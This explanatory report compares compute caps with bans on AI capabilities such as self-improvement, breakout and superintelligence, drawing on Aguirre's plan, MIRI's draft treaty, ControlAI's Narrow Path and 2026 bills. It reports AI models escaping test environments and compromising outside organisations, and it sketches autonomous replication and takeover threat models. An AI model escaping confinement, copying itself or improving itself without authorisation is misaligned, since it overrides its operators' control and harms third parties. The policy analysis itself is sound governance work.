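# Compute caps versus bans on specific AI capabilities such as self-improvement

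## Two kinds of rule for stopping AGI

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means an AI system that could do most of the mental work people do, across many fields and without supervision. Superintelligence means a system that would do it far better than people can. Several companies are trying to build both. A growing number of scientists, campaigners and legislators want governments to stop them, at least for a time, but disagree about what the law should forbid.

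One proposal is a compute cap, a legal limit on how much computation anyone may use to train or run an AI system. The other is a capability ban, a rule against making or running a system with a defined property, however much computation went into it. That property might be the ability to improve itself or to outthink people in general. In September 2026, legislators in Washington and London put forward bills to ban superintelligence. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) connected this push with growing fear of systems that escape human control.

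### How a model is made, and what compute buys

A large AI model is a very long list of numbers, called parameters, in a fixed arrangement called the architecture. At first the parameters are close to random and the model is useless. In pre-training, a computer has the model predict what comes next in a passage of text, measures the error (the loss), and adjusts the parameters to make that error slightly smaller. The computer repeats this over a large part of the text on the internet.

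Developers then train the model further by fine-tuning it on examples of good answers and by using reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. Running the trained model is called inference. When someone asks a chatbot to summarise a letter from the bank, for example, the computer does only the arithmetic needed for the reply, and the parameters don't change.

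Engineers measure compute in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total used to produce a model, and inference compute is the amount used to run it. According to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024), one Nvidia A100, an AI chip now several generations old, performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10^20 in a week. At that speed, a thousand of these chips would take about a year to perform 10^25 FLOP, a figure that recurs in legislation. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* (Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues) compares the count of operations to the distance a car has covered, and a chip's speed, measured in FLOP/s, to the car's speed. A law can limit either the number of operations or the speed of the chips.

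Regulators care about compute because adding it tends to improve models predictably. For a given architecture and training method, the loss falls along a fairly smooth curve, called a scaling law, as developers add compute. Lower loss tends to bring better performance at the tasks people care about. Developers have therefore used more compute, and by Heim and Koessler's count the amount used in training runs has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. At that rate, training runs would take about twenty months to grow from one legal limit to another ten times higher.

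The curves predict loss, though, which is only loosely tied to any particular skill. Pistillo and colleagues describe "occasional surprising leaps" in performance as compute rises. Heim and Koessler concede that some models with enormous training runs pose little danger while some small ones pose a good deal. Better methods also keep lowering the compute needed for a given capability.

There is also a dispute about which compute to count. Fine-tuning and similar improvements can raise a model's abilities as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute would. Yet fine-tuning usually took only about 1% of the pre-training compute, and 14% in the largest case Heim and Koessler knew of, excluding a small robotics model. They therefore advise regulators to count only pre-training. A recital of the EU's AI Act, by contrast, says the count should include all compute meant to improve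 the model before release. The choice matters little for a rule that only requires a report, but it could matter a lot for a cap, since a developer at the limit would shift its effort to whatever the law left out. The 1% figure dates from 2024 and may no longer hold, because developers have since put far more compute into reinforcement learning.

Inference raises a similar difficulty, because a model often solves a problem better when it can use more computation. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has called for hard national and international limits on the computation used to train neural networks and to run them, with security measures in the hardware to verify compliance (Aguirre, 2023).

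### The properties at issue

Aguirre defines AGI as AI that combines high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. Such a system could handle an office's accounts, lease negotiations and software without supervision.

Superintelligence is AI substantially more capable than humans at all or nearly all cognitive tasks. A chess program on a phone already beats every grandmaster, and a superintelligence would have that kind of lead in law, engineering, persuasion and AI research together. Drafters have found the idea hard to define. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced their bill in early September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, covered systems that "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks. The text they introduced about three weeks later covers a system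 that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026), in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. The earlier wording would have included much of what most people mean by AGI, which Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) describes as AI that could equal human reasoning.

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building better AI systems, which build better ones in turn, with little or no human work. An AI coding assistant would be doing this if it designed its own replacement, and the replacement designed the next one, without the programmer's help. An assistant that writes half of a programmer's code doesn't qualify, because the programmer is still doing the building. The British prime minister, Andy Burnham, told a committee of MPs that the prospect of recursive self-improvement "has come a lot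 closer in recent months", according to Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026).

Autonomous replication is an AI system copying itself to other computers and keeping itself running without human help. For example, a program might open a cloud-computing account, pay the bill with money it earned from odd jobs online, install a copy of itself there, and open another account when the provider closes the first.

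Breakout, in which an AI system leaves the computing environment its operators confined it to, has already happened. Mondaq's *Will The UK Change Its Course On AI Regulation?* (2026) describes two cases. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped the closed environment in which it was testing their hacking skills and had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. Anthropic reviewed its own tests and found that its models had reached the internet and compromised three organisations, which it attributed to a misunderstanding with its testing partner about the set-up. A ban on systems *able* to break out would depend on the model's skill, whereas a ban on breakout itself would also cover escapes caused by a badly configured network.

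### Limiting the fuel or forbidding the bomb

A government that fears a nuclear reactor's operator might make a bomb can limit how much fuel the operator holds, or it can ban bombs. A compute cap is like the fuel limit, and a ban on a capability such as self-improvement is like the ban on bombs. Inspectors can weigh fuel before anyone misuses it, and they will get the same figure even if they disagree about the operator's motives. But the limit also restricts operators who would only ever have made electricity, and an engineer who learns to build a bomb with less fuel can do so without breaking it. A ban on bombs directly prohibits what the government fears, but to prevent a bomb, the government has to find out that someone is about to build one.

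Compute is an input to training, so a developer has to secure its chips before a large training run and can estimate the total compute in advance. Heim and Koessler add that outside parties such as cloud providers can check the figure without seeing the developer's secrets. The essay *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* describes the industry's dependence on large amounts of compute from one very specific supply chain as a significant source of leverage for anyone who wants to restrain it.

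A capability cannot be measured that early. Developers mostly learn what a model can do by testing it during or after training, so Heim and Koessler rule out capability tests as a first filter for regulators. A developer could break a capability ban before anyone, including the developer, knew that the model had the banned capability. Superintelligence is also harder to define than the bomb. Physicists agree on what a bomb is, but the sponsors of the American bill revised their definition of superintelligence within a month.

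### Thresholds in existing law

Existing laws that refer to compute almost always use it as a threshold above which certain duties begin. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer may still train such a model, and larger ones later, but must notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents, and keep the model and its hardware secure.

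The United States had a similar rule for a little over a year. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, required companies training a model with more than 10^26 operations to tell the government about their training plans, their protection of the model's parameters and the results of their safety tests. The order also required companies to report any computing cluster they owned above a set speed in FLOP/s, even if no one had trained a model on it. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

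In 2024, California's legislature passed a bill covering models trained with more than the same 10^26 operations, if the compute cost more than $100 million. The bill set a lower threshold of 3 × 10^25 operations for fine-tuning a covered model at a cost above $10 million. The governor vetoed it. California and New York have since enacted laws that use 10^26 operations to define frontier models. These laws impose duties on developers, such as publishing safety plans and reporting serious incidents, but do not limit the size of training runs.

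The best-known defenders of these thresholds support them as filters rather than as prohibitions. Heim and Koessler want to use compute to pick out the models worth a closer look, then use capability tests and other evidence to settle what the developer must do. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny". A filter can tolerate mistakes. If it misses a dangerous model, other rules may still apply. If it catches a harmless one, the developer loses some time on paperwork, whereas a cap set at the same number would forbid the model. Advocates of caps therefore need a stronger argument than the one that supports the thresholds.

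The Sanders–Casar bill shows that the same compute threshold can trigger different rules. Its definition of advanced AI uses 10^25 operations, the EU's figure. In the EU, a developer that reaches this threshold must notify the European Commission. The bill would instead impose a pause until a new federal Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and safety rules in place. The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* reports that during the pause no one could train, modify or fine-tune a system above the threshold, or deploy one not yet released. This is a temporary compute cap, and the head of the new department would adjust the figure every year.

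### What legislatures have enacted

No country appears to have enacted a compute cap or a ban on superintelligence by December 2026. The American bill, S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House, went to committee in both chambers and had not become law by early November. Sanders intends to revive it when the new Congress meets in January, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. President Trump, by contrast, has ruled out even mandatory licensing before a company releases a new model, in Executive Order 14409.

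The British bill is less likely to pass. ControlAI, a nonprofit that warns of extinction from AI, drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill, and the Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, a type that rarely becomes law. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that more than 70 MPs and peers had asked Burnham to back it. The government had already declined. Figueiredo (2026) reported in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that ministers did not think a ban was the "right approach" but were exploring narrower measures against risks to national security. The bill's second reading, its first full debate, was due on 13 November, and it was unlikely to get much further, according to Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up*. A Commons committee has listed the lack of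 any power to restrict or halt unsafe development among ten gaps in British law, according to Society for Computers & Law's *Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*.

### Which rule bears the weight

Both bills mix the two kinds of rule and use the word "precursor", but they mean different things by it. The American bill would ban systems that show "superintelligence precursor characteristics", which are capabilities. Roll Call mentions helping to design weapons of mass destruction, deceiving humans and modifying one's own functions. In the British bill, as Mondaq describes it, precursors are the resources and inputs that someone could use to build a superintelligence. These could include chips and compute, so a ban that specifies no number of FLOP could still limit hardware.

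Most other published plans also combine the two kinds of rule, with different emphases. *A Narrow Path*, a 2024 plan to keep anyone from building superintelligence for twenty years, starts with conditions on what AI systems may be able to do. The blogger starship006 (2024), who thinks those conditions are costly and likely to be unpopular, lists them, beginning with "No AIs improving AIs". In his later essay *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre again makes global limits on training and inference compute central to his answer to superintelligence.

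One way to tell which rule a plan mainly relies on is to ask how it would treat a system that broke one rule and kept the other. Under the Sanders–Casar bill, a superintelligence trained with less than 10^25 operations would be permanently illegal, while a harmless model above that line would have to wait for the new department's rules and then obtain a charter. The bill therefore relies mainly on the ban, and the compute limit provides time to implement it. Under a hard limit like Aguirre's, any training run over the line is illegal, even if the model would have been harmless, and some other rule is needed to stop a dangerous model that stays under it.

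## The case for capping compute

In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), Aguirre proposes capping training compute at 10^27 FLOP, a hundred times the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and the speed at which any AI system runs at 10^20 FLOP/s. He wants the training cap to keep systems from becoming too powerful and the speed cap to keep them from working too fast. In March 2025 he believed that no one had yet trained a model with that much compute. By his rough conversion, running a system at the speed limit would take about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Such a system would perform 10^27 FLOP in a little under four months.

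Aguirre aims both caps at superintelligence. *How to not build AGI*, a chapter of the essay, separates the AI development that governments must prevent from the development they only have to manage. Superintelligence is in the first category, so he wants the rule against it to be as crisp as possible. The rule also has to be international, since a developer could otherwise move to a country without it. Powerful general-purpose systems already exist and involve many grey areas, and he would leave them to regulators.

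### Adding up the compute behind a model

To enforce a cap, regulators need a rule about which computation to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training. Aguirre would count far more. For any model output, such as a translated contract, he would include every earlier computation whose result could have affected it. He calls this set the compute causal graph.

The graph includes the computation used to run the model, train it and prepare its data. If some of that data came from another AI model, the graph also includes the computation that went into that model, and so on backwards. The tracing stops where a person has significantly changed the input. Computation counts in doubtful cases unless there is a clear reason to think it had no effect.

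This matters most for distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model (the student) on the outputs of a larger one (the teacher). Training the teacher differently would have changed its outputs and therefore what the student learned, so the teacher's training is part of the student's graph.

Suppose a company trains a teacher with 8 × 10^26 FLOP. It uses another 10^25 FLOP to have the teacher write practice problems with solutions, and 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train a student on them. By the usual count the student took 3 × 10^25 FLOP. By Aguirre's count it took

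8 × 10^26 + 0.1 × 10^26 + 0.3 × 10^26 = 8.4 × 10^26 FLOP,

which is 28 times as much, though still legal. If the teacher had taken 9.8 × 10^26 FLOP, the same student would have come to 1.02 × 10^27 and broken the cap, even though the teacher was legal. Without this rule, a company could train a model just under the cap, have it write the training data for another model just under the cap, and keep going. Every run would be legal while the total kept growing.

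Developers also train trial versions of a model and discard most of them. Aguirre does not count the discarded versions if a person chose which to discard, seemingly because the tracing stops at human decisions. When a program picks the version with the best score, the other versions' scores help determine the choice, so their computation could have changed the final output. Ten trials of 2 × 10^26 FLOP each count as 2 × 10^27, twice the cap, if a program chooses, but as 2 × 10^26 if a person does. A company could therefore be tempted to have an employee sign off on the program's ranking.

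The definition has another awkward result if read strictly. Because some of the text on the internet comes from chatbots, a developer who trained a new model on a fresh copy of the web would have to add those chatbots' training compute to the new model's total, except where a person had significantly edited the text. Aguirre leaves these details to a standards body, such as the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Developers would at first report good-faith estimates every quarter, and later attach cryptographic proof of the total to everything a model produced.

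He similarly measures speed as the compute that goes into a system's next output divided by the time since its last one. The limit applies to a system of connected models and software. A company that answers a million unrelated customers apparently wouldn't have to add up the compute it uses for all of them, because one customer's answer doesn't affect another's.

### From an American pause to a treaty

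Aguirre's example of how governments could impose the caps begins with the United States acting alone. The executive branch asks every company that is based in the country, does business there or uses American-made chips to stop any new training run that might exceed 10^27 FLOP. It urges other countries with AI developers to do the same, and warns them that it may lift the pause if they don't. He estimates that this limit would have outlawed no existing model in early 2025, so it would have caused little disruption as a first step.

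Within about a year, US regulators would require developers to register every training run they expected to exceed 10^25 FLOP. Chip makers would have to build controls into their hardware and the software that drives it. Anyone with a tightly connected cluster capable of 10^18 FLOP/s, about a thousand H100s, would need regular permission to keep computing from a remote "governor", by default the company that sold the chips. Chip holders would report their total computation to a government agency.

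The United States, China and any other country able to make advanced chips would then negotiate a treaty creating an agency modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear facilities. Member countries could get technical help with managing their AI systems, while export controls would keep the best chips from countries that stayed out. The agency and its members would agree on limits, which would become law in each member country. The agency could later lower the cap to make up for better algorithms, or raise it if developers could offer something close to a proof of safety.

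### What remains legal below the cap

Below the caps, Aguirre would sort AI systems by the three properties in his definition of AGI. A system is strong in autonomy if it can carry out many-step tasks or complex real-world actions with little human oversight. Self-driving cars are one of his examples. It is strong in generality if it can do many things that no one specifically trained it to do, and strong in intelligence if it matches human experts at the tasks it does best. By his examples, GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, is strong only in generality.

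The more of these properties a system has, the more the developer must do. Much of this work is preparing safety cases, which are documented arguments, with evidence, that a system's risk is below a stated level.

| Risk tier | Systems covered | Before training | Before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Weak in all three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Depends on risk and use; possibly an approved safety case |
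| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | Approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | Approval of a safety and security plan | Safety case guaranteeing bounded risk, plus features such as a kill switch no one can remove |
| RT-4 | Above 10^27 FLOP in training or 10^20 FLOP/s in use | Prohibited | Prohibited |

RT-3 systems are AGI, which Aguirre wants to keep companies from building. Yet a company could legally build one below the caps if the national authority approved its plan in advance. He accepts this because he thinks only a very low compute limit would be likely to prevent AGI. He hopes that RT-3's heavy requirements and strict liability, which makes developers pay for harm even if they weren't at fault, will lead companies to avoid AGI until they can make it safe. But if an authority approved plans too readily, the compute limit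 would not stop an AGI that took 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train.

### MIRI's agreement

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit, wants a much lower limit. Its researchers expect that superintelligence, if anyone builds it soon, will probably cause human extinction. In May 2025 its governance team published *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda built around an "Off Switch", the technical, legal and institutional means to stop frontier AI development on demand. The team expected the world to need it, perhaps for decades.

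In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published a draft agreement, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It proposes a coalition, led by the United States and China, that would halt the advance of general AI while letting people keep using existing systems. The draft bans superintelligence by name and enforces the ban through limits on training compute. If a developer exceeds those limits without authorisation, the coalition would assume that it is trying to build superintelligence, without anyone having to prove intent.

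The agreement would ban training new models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to apply first, submit its training code and give officials supervised access to its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre would both have to approve the run in writing, after checking that the code used only techniques on an approved list. Officials could ask for copies of the partly trained model and halt the run if it showed worrying abilities. Below 10^22 FLOP, anyone could train a model without applying. The coalition's technical body could exempt uses it considered safe, such as self-driving vehicles and medical technology, even above the cap.

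Existing models need a separate rule. Scher and colleagues estimate that by mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10^24 FLOP. Many are free to download, so no government could recall them. The rule would let people keep running existing models but cap further training of each one, whether by fine-tuning or reinforcement learning, at 10^23 FLOP.

The agreement would also require anyone with a cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to place it in a declared facility that inspectors could monitor. Scher and colleagues chose 16 partly by calculating how long a hidden cluster would take to complete an illegal training run. An H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, or roughly twice that with the lower-precision arithmetic that developers can use in training. In practice a developer might get half of the higher speed, so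 16 chips would manage about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. At that rate, a hidden cluster could complete a run of 10^22 FLOP, which would need approval, in a week. A run of 10^24 FLOP, which would be prohibited, would take two years.

The agreement would also restrict some research, including work on more efficient training methods and better chips, because a developer could otherwise make more capable models without using more compute.

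### Why the two caps are a thousandfold apart

Aguirre set his cap above the compute used to train any model that existed at the time, while Scher and colleagues set theirs slightly below the amount used for models near the frontier in mid-2025. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model trained with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, used about three times as much compute as Scher and colleagues would allow, but less than a three-hundredth of what Aguirre would. It also falls below the 10^25 FLOP at which Aguirre would have developers register a training run.

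Part of the gap exists because the caps have different purposes. Aguirre's is a backstop to licensing and liability, which are meant to deal with AGI first. MIRI's agreement has no licensing route to AGI, and its cap has to stop progress before anyone builds a system that can automate AI research. Scher and colleagues add that once a model can do serious harm, governments have to control how people run it as well as how they train it. Because that would be more intrusive, they want to stop development earlier, and they set no speed limit like Aguirre's on running a model.

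Caution is another reason the cap is so low. No one knows how much compute it would take to produce a dangerous model, and Scher and colleagues think setting the cap too high would be far worse than setting it too low. They also expect training methods to improve before any treaty takes effect, so that 10^24 FLOP would produce a more capable model than it does now. Their figures are still guesses. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, published on the companion website to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, uses the same limits on training and describes many of its numbers as best guesses that need more study.

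MIRI's cap of 10^24 FLOP is harder to enforce than Aguirre's cap of 10^27. A cluster of a thousand H100s is about the size at which Aguirre would start to require a governor's permission. At the chip speeds Scher and colleagues assume, it would reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 days and 10^27 in about 32 years. Regulators could therefore leave a cluster of a few hundred chips mostly alone under Aguirre's cap but not under MIRI's.

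*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance: Building the Pause Button* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap et al., 2025) falls between the two. The paper came out of AI Safety Camp, a programme that supports volunteer research teams. It gives 10^25 FLOP as an example of an initial ceiling but focuses more on how officials would adjust it. An expert panel would regularly revise the ceiling using a broad set of capability tests. If a developer reached a given score with less compute than anyone had needed before, the panel could lower the ceiling. For example, if a score that used to take 10^25 FLOP now took 4 × 10^24, the panel might lower the ceiling to 4 × 10^24, and then further to leave a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise.

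*How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals for international AI agreements, of which four give figures for compute:

| Plan | Training prohibited above | Running speed prohibited above | Oversight begins at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 10^24 FLOP | No figure | 10^22 FLOP, or 16 H100s |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10^25 FLOP | No figure | No figure |
| *A Narrow Path* | 10^27 FLOP | 10^19 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^17 FLOP/s |
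| Aguirre | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP/s | 10^25 FLOP, or 10^18 FLOP/s |

The 10^25 limit in the second row is less firm than the others. Al Ramiah and colleagues mention it as a figure that regulatory proposals often cite, and say that crossing it would trigger closer scrutiny.

### Why limit compute

These plans use compute as a stand-in for danger. Scher and colleagues say they would rather set limits "based on the capabilities of the trained system", but settle for compute because a developer can estimate it before training. Aguirre thinks it is much harder to stop after training, because a company that has paid for a powerful model will be under great pressure to use it, and someone may leak or steal the model.

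A compute limit also works against dangers no one has thought of, because it applies to a model whatever the model turns out to be able to do. Al Ramiah and colleagues reject capability tests as the main trigger for a pause because examiners can only test for dangers they already have in mind. Coverage of unforeseen dangers is probably the best argument for a cap over a list of banned abilities, at least as long as dangerous models need a lot of compute.

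Compute is also easy to express as a number, which helps when rivals make a treaty. Scher and colleagues point to the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited underground nuclear tests to 150 kilotons. The number left the two sides less room to argue over the meaning of words. Al Ramiah and colleagues considered other measures, such as how fast chips exchange data with memory and with one another. These affect what a cluster can do, but they are too complicated and variable to give a clear trigger. Compute is not always simple to count, though. An inspector can total the operations a cluster performed last month, but to get Aguirre's total, the inspector would also need to know where the training data came from and whether a person or a program rejected the trial models.

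Large amounts of compute are also hard to hide. Software can be copied and sent across a border in seconds, but chips are physical goods that need buildings and a great deal of electricity. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, an opinion piece from October 2026, argues that anyone cheating on a global pause would need hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years to go significantly beyond current frontier models such as OpenAI's Astra. They would also have to convince the world that the chips were doing something else, such as serving customers. Smaller operations are easier to conceal. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies could probably find data centres of about 10,000 H100s. They are unsure about a thousand, and below a hundred they expect the search to become quite difficult. The difficulty of hiding compute therefore supports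 Aguirre's cap more strongly than MIRI's.

Governments can also regulate the supply of new chips through a handful of companies. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes about 90% of the most advanced processors. TSMC and its competitors depend on lithography machines that only the Dutch firm ASML produces, and ASML buys its mirrors from a single German firm, Zeiss. Two or three companies dominate the market for the specialised memory these chips use. A government would find it much harder to copy this whole supply chain than to build its own centrifuges to enrich uranium in secret, though Scher and colleagues note that China has begun to develop its own chain.

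Aguirre argues that because there are so few suppliers, a cap would need the cooperation of only a few large companies, with no mass surveillance, and that most people who buy computers would hardly notice it. This is plausible for a limit that takes effect at a thousand H100s, but at MIRI's threshold of 16, inspectors would also have to deal with many universities and small firms.

Some newer plans also restrict compute, but without putting a FLOP limit on each training run. A research group whose members wrote the Mint piece wants to halt production of chips that can train frontier models. Factories would instead make chips that can only run approved models, in some cases with the model's parameters built into the circuits, and governments would phase out the older chips. The group thinks such a pause could last a decade or more.

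Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, would limit the share of compute that a company may spend on making its models more capable. Companies would disclose how they divide their compute, and an independent auditor would check. In their example, a company cuts this research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%. They estimate that a 15% limit from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion, a rapid burst of AI improving AI, by about a year. They think that is probably too little to prevent an AI takeover, and would use the year to put a more durable plan in place. They suggest two such plans, one of which is MIRI's agreement.

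### What the authors concede

Aguirre calls a compute limit "a somewhat blunt tool" because compute is only a proxy for capability, which is a proxy for risk. He expects the caps to prevent a runaway to superintelligence, but says they might still allow some powerful and dangerous systems. He also expects objections over privacy and surveillance. He admits that at the national level the scheme would look a lot like nationalising computation, though he would prefer that to a government taking over the most powerful AI.

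Scher and colleagues list the drawbacks of their plan more fully. People would lose the benefits of more capable AI, the United States would give up its lead, inspectors might leak secrets, and an authoritarian government could misuse the power to monitor chips and researchers. The plan might also fail. A country could break the agreement openly and, because the chips would still exist, might build a superintelligence before anyone stopped it. Someone could also find a way to build advanced AI with far less compute, and the cap would not prevent this.

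Scher and colleagues' cap on training also does little about models that already exist. In August 2025 they judged that no existing model could substantially advance the creation of superintelligence just by running, which made it tolerable to leave those models in use. That judgment is now more than a year old, and Larsen and Dean think an intelligence explosion is close enough that a one-year delay is worth fighting for. If the judgment no longer holds, governments would also have to monitor how people use existing models, and Scher and colleagues don't know how difficult that would be.

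Every author also concedes that a fixed cap weakens as algorithms improve and chips get cheaper. Al Ramiah and colleagues would keep revising the cap, and Scher and colleagues would restrict the research that makes revision necessary. Aguirre would let his international agency lower the cap, but he says the amount of compute might one day become largely irrelevant. Governments would then need rules based on risk or capability instead.

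## The case for banning defined capabilities

Compute is only a stand-in for danger, so some campaigners want the law to ban dangerous capabilities directly. ControlAI, which drafted the British superintelligence bill, published a plan for this in October 2024. *A Narrow Path* sets conditions that AI systems must meet and proposes laws and institutions to enforce them. No AI may improve other AIs, be able to break out of its environment, or reach a superhuman level at general tasks. AIs also may not be "unbounded", which roughly means that the developer can't show in advance what the system won't do.

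Andrea Miotti, the founder and director of ControlAI, argues against relying on compute alone in the Future of Life Institute Podcast episode *Andrea Miotti on a Narrow Path to Safe, Transformative AI*. He compares intelligence with temperature, which people had no clear way to measure until a few centuries ago. Anyone can tell that a mouse is cleverer than a flower, but there is no scale for placing an AI model at the level of a cat, a dog or a person. He considers compute the best substitute available, but scaling laws don't predict when a model will program as well as a professional or start to persuade people.

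Methods also improve while compute stays the same. Miotti mentions the Chinchilla scaling laws, a 2022 result from the AI company DeepMind on how to split a given amount of compute between a larger model and more training text. Developers who followed it got much better models for the same compute. He also mentions a model OpenAI had just released that did far more computation while answering a question, which a count of training compute leaves out.

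These are good reasons not to rely on compute alone, but they are also a problem for a ban on capabilities, because a developer who can't predict what a model will be able to do can't be sure of obeying the ban.

### Twenty years without superintelligence

The plan has three phases. In Phase 0, Safety, countries would immediately pass laws and set up institutions to stop the development of AI that people can't control. If governments do this properly, ControlAI expects that no one will build superintelligence for the next 20 years. Phase 1, Stability, would add international institutions, because national rules could collapse if a rival state or a rogue group developed such AI anyway. In Phase 2, Flourishing, scientists would develop a science of intelligence, including ways to measure it, and engineers would learn to make AI systems that are safe by design. ControlAI hopes this will lead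 to AI powerful enough to transform the economy while people stay in charge of it.

Miotti calls the 20-year figure a "forcing function" that made the team ask whether their measures together would stop superintelligence for that long. Otherwise, they might have settled for a feeling that each measure would help a little. He also thinks governments need about that long to build institutions and agree on rules, and he expects some of the work to overrun.

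The period is longer than the three to 15 years in which the plan estimates superintelligence could arrive. The lower figure is close to what Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested. The higher one allows for a future in which adding compute brings smaller gains and progress comes mainly from better algorithms. ControlAI therefore needs rules that would still work in that future, when a compute cap would be weakest.

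The podcast's host raised the objection that institutions able to stop everyone on earth from building superintelligence would have an authoritarian degree of control. Miotti replied that people are also forbidden to build nuclear or biological weapons in their back gardens, and are glad of it. But states prevent home-made nuclear bombs largely by controlling uranium and plutonium, so his comparison supports limiting chips at least as much as banning capabilities.

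He also stressed that the plan would leave much of AI development alone. On current trends, he said, most labour would be automated even without superintelligence, and work and education would look completely different within five to ten years. That may not reassure people who worry about unemployment, but it shows that ControlAI presents the ban as a narrow rule against one kind of system.

### What the four conditions forbid

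ControlAI later turned the conditions into a proposal that any government could adopt, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*. The proposal would make the AI safety institutes that several governments have set up to study advanced AI into independent regulators with the power to license developers, enforce the bans and punish violations.

ControlAI wants to ban AIs from improving AIs so that no one sets off an intelligence explosion by accident. The ban would keep the loop in which AI helps build better AI slow enough for people to supervise. The group also fears that someone could use AI to get around the other limits. Under the plan, an AI may not play a major part in research or development that improves AI. A language model that trained itself by adjusting its own parameters would break the rule. An engineer at an AI company could still let an assistant correct typos or write a trivial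 function, though critics doubt that anyone can draw a line between such minor help and a major part.

The plan limits this rule to "found systems", which are programs that a computer finds through mathematical optimisation rather than code that a person writes. ControlAI says this leaves most ordinary software untouched. The limit exempts little of the AI industry, because developers produce chatbots such as ChatGPT by this kind of optimisation.

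The rule on breakout applies to what a system is able to do, so a system could violate it without ever escaping. The OpenAI models that got out of a closed test in July 2026 would have been illegal before they left. ControlAI would also let the regulator forbid access that an operator had deliberately granted, if its extent was "unsafe by design". For example, if a company gave an AI agent the passwords to its email, bank account and cloud servers, the regulator could decide that the agent can reach too much, even though it hasn't escaped from anything. ControlAI also wants the regulator to prohibit unauthorised replication, though its list of banned capabilities has no separate entry for it.

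ControlAI calls an AI system unbounded if it has no safety case, meaning a robust argument that the system won't use the capabilities that worry the regulator. The British defence ministry's definition, which the World Economic Forum (2025) cites in discussing how governments could enforce red lines for AI, also ties a safety case to a given application in a given environment. A safety case for a model that sorts X-rays inside one hospital wouldn't cover the same model giving medical advice to the public.

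ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* would put the burden of proof on developers, who would have to demonstrate, before running an AI, that it won't use forbidden capabilities. The maker of a chess program could do so easily, because the program can only choose moves. The maker of an agent that writes and runs code would have to explain why the agent couldn't use that code to leave its environment or train another model. That might take test results, a description of the barriers around the agent, and a plan for what happens if a barrier fails. If the explanation didn't convince the regulator, the agent would be illegal even if it had never used a forbidden capability.

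This condition would probably change the most of the four. The regulator would only have to say which abilities it was worried about, not discover the dangerous ones itself. An ability that no one had thought to list would still get through, the weakness Al Ramiah and colleagues see in capability tests.

How strict the condition is depends on what evidence the regulator accepts, and Miotti's account of current models suggests that it would be very strict. He compares reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making chatbots behave, to raising an animal one doesn't understand by giving it treats and hitting it with a stick. The training reveals little about how the model represents what it has learned, or what it will do in an unfamiliar setting. If so, it is hard to see how any company could write a convincing safety case for a leading general-purpose model today. A strict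 regulator would have to ban those models, which goes far beyond banning superintelligence. If the regulator accepted weaker evidence, the condition would offer much less protection.

The last condition is that AI systems must not surpass human intelligence in general tasks. According to Miotti, no one can yet measure intelligence in machines, and the plan leaves developing a measure to Phase 2. Until then, a regulator has to use a proxy to decide which systems are getting too close to that limit, and ControlAI uses compute.

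### Licences and penalties

ControlAI proposes three licences. A developer would need a training licence to train a model with more than 10^25 FLOP. The application would include detailed plans for reducing risk, in line with what companies promised at the 2024 Seoul AI summit, and procedures for shutting down a system whose risk turned out to be unacceptable. A cloud provider or data centre operating above 10^17 FLOP/s would need a compute licence, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. A company building a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would approve automatically unless the company had significantly increased the model's capabilities.

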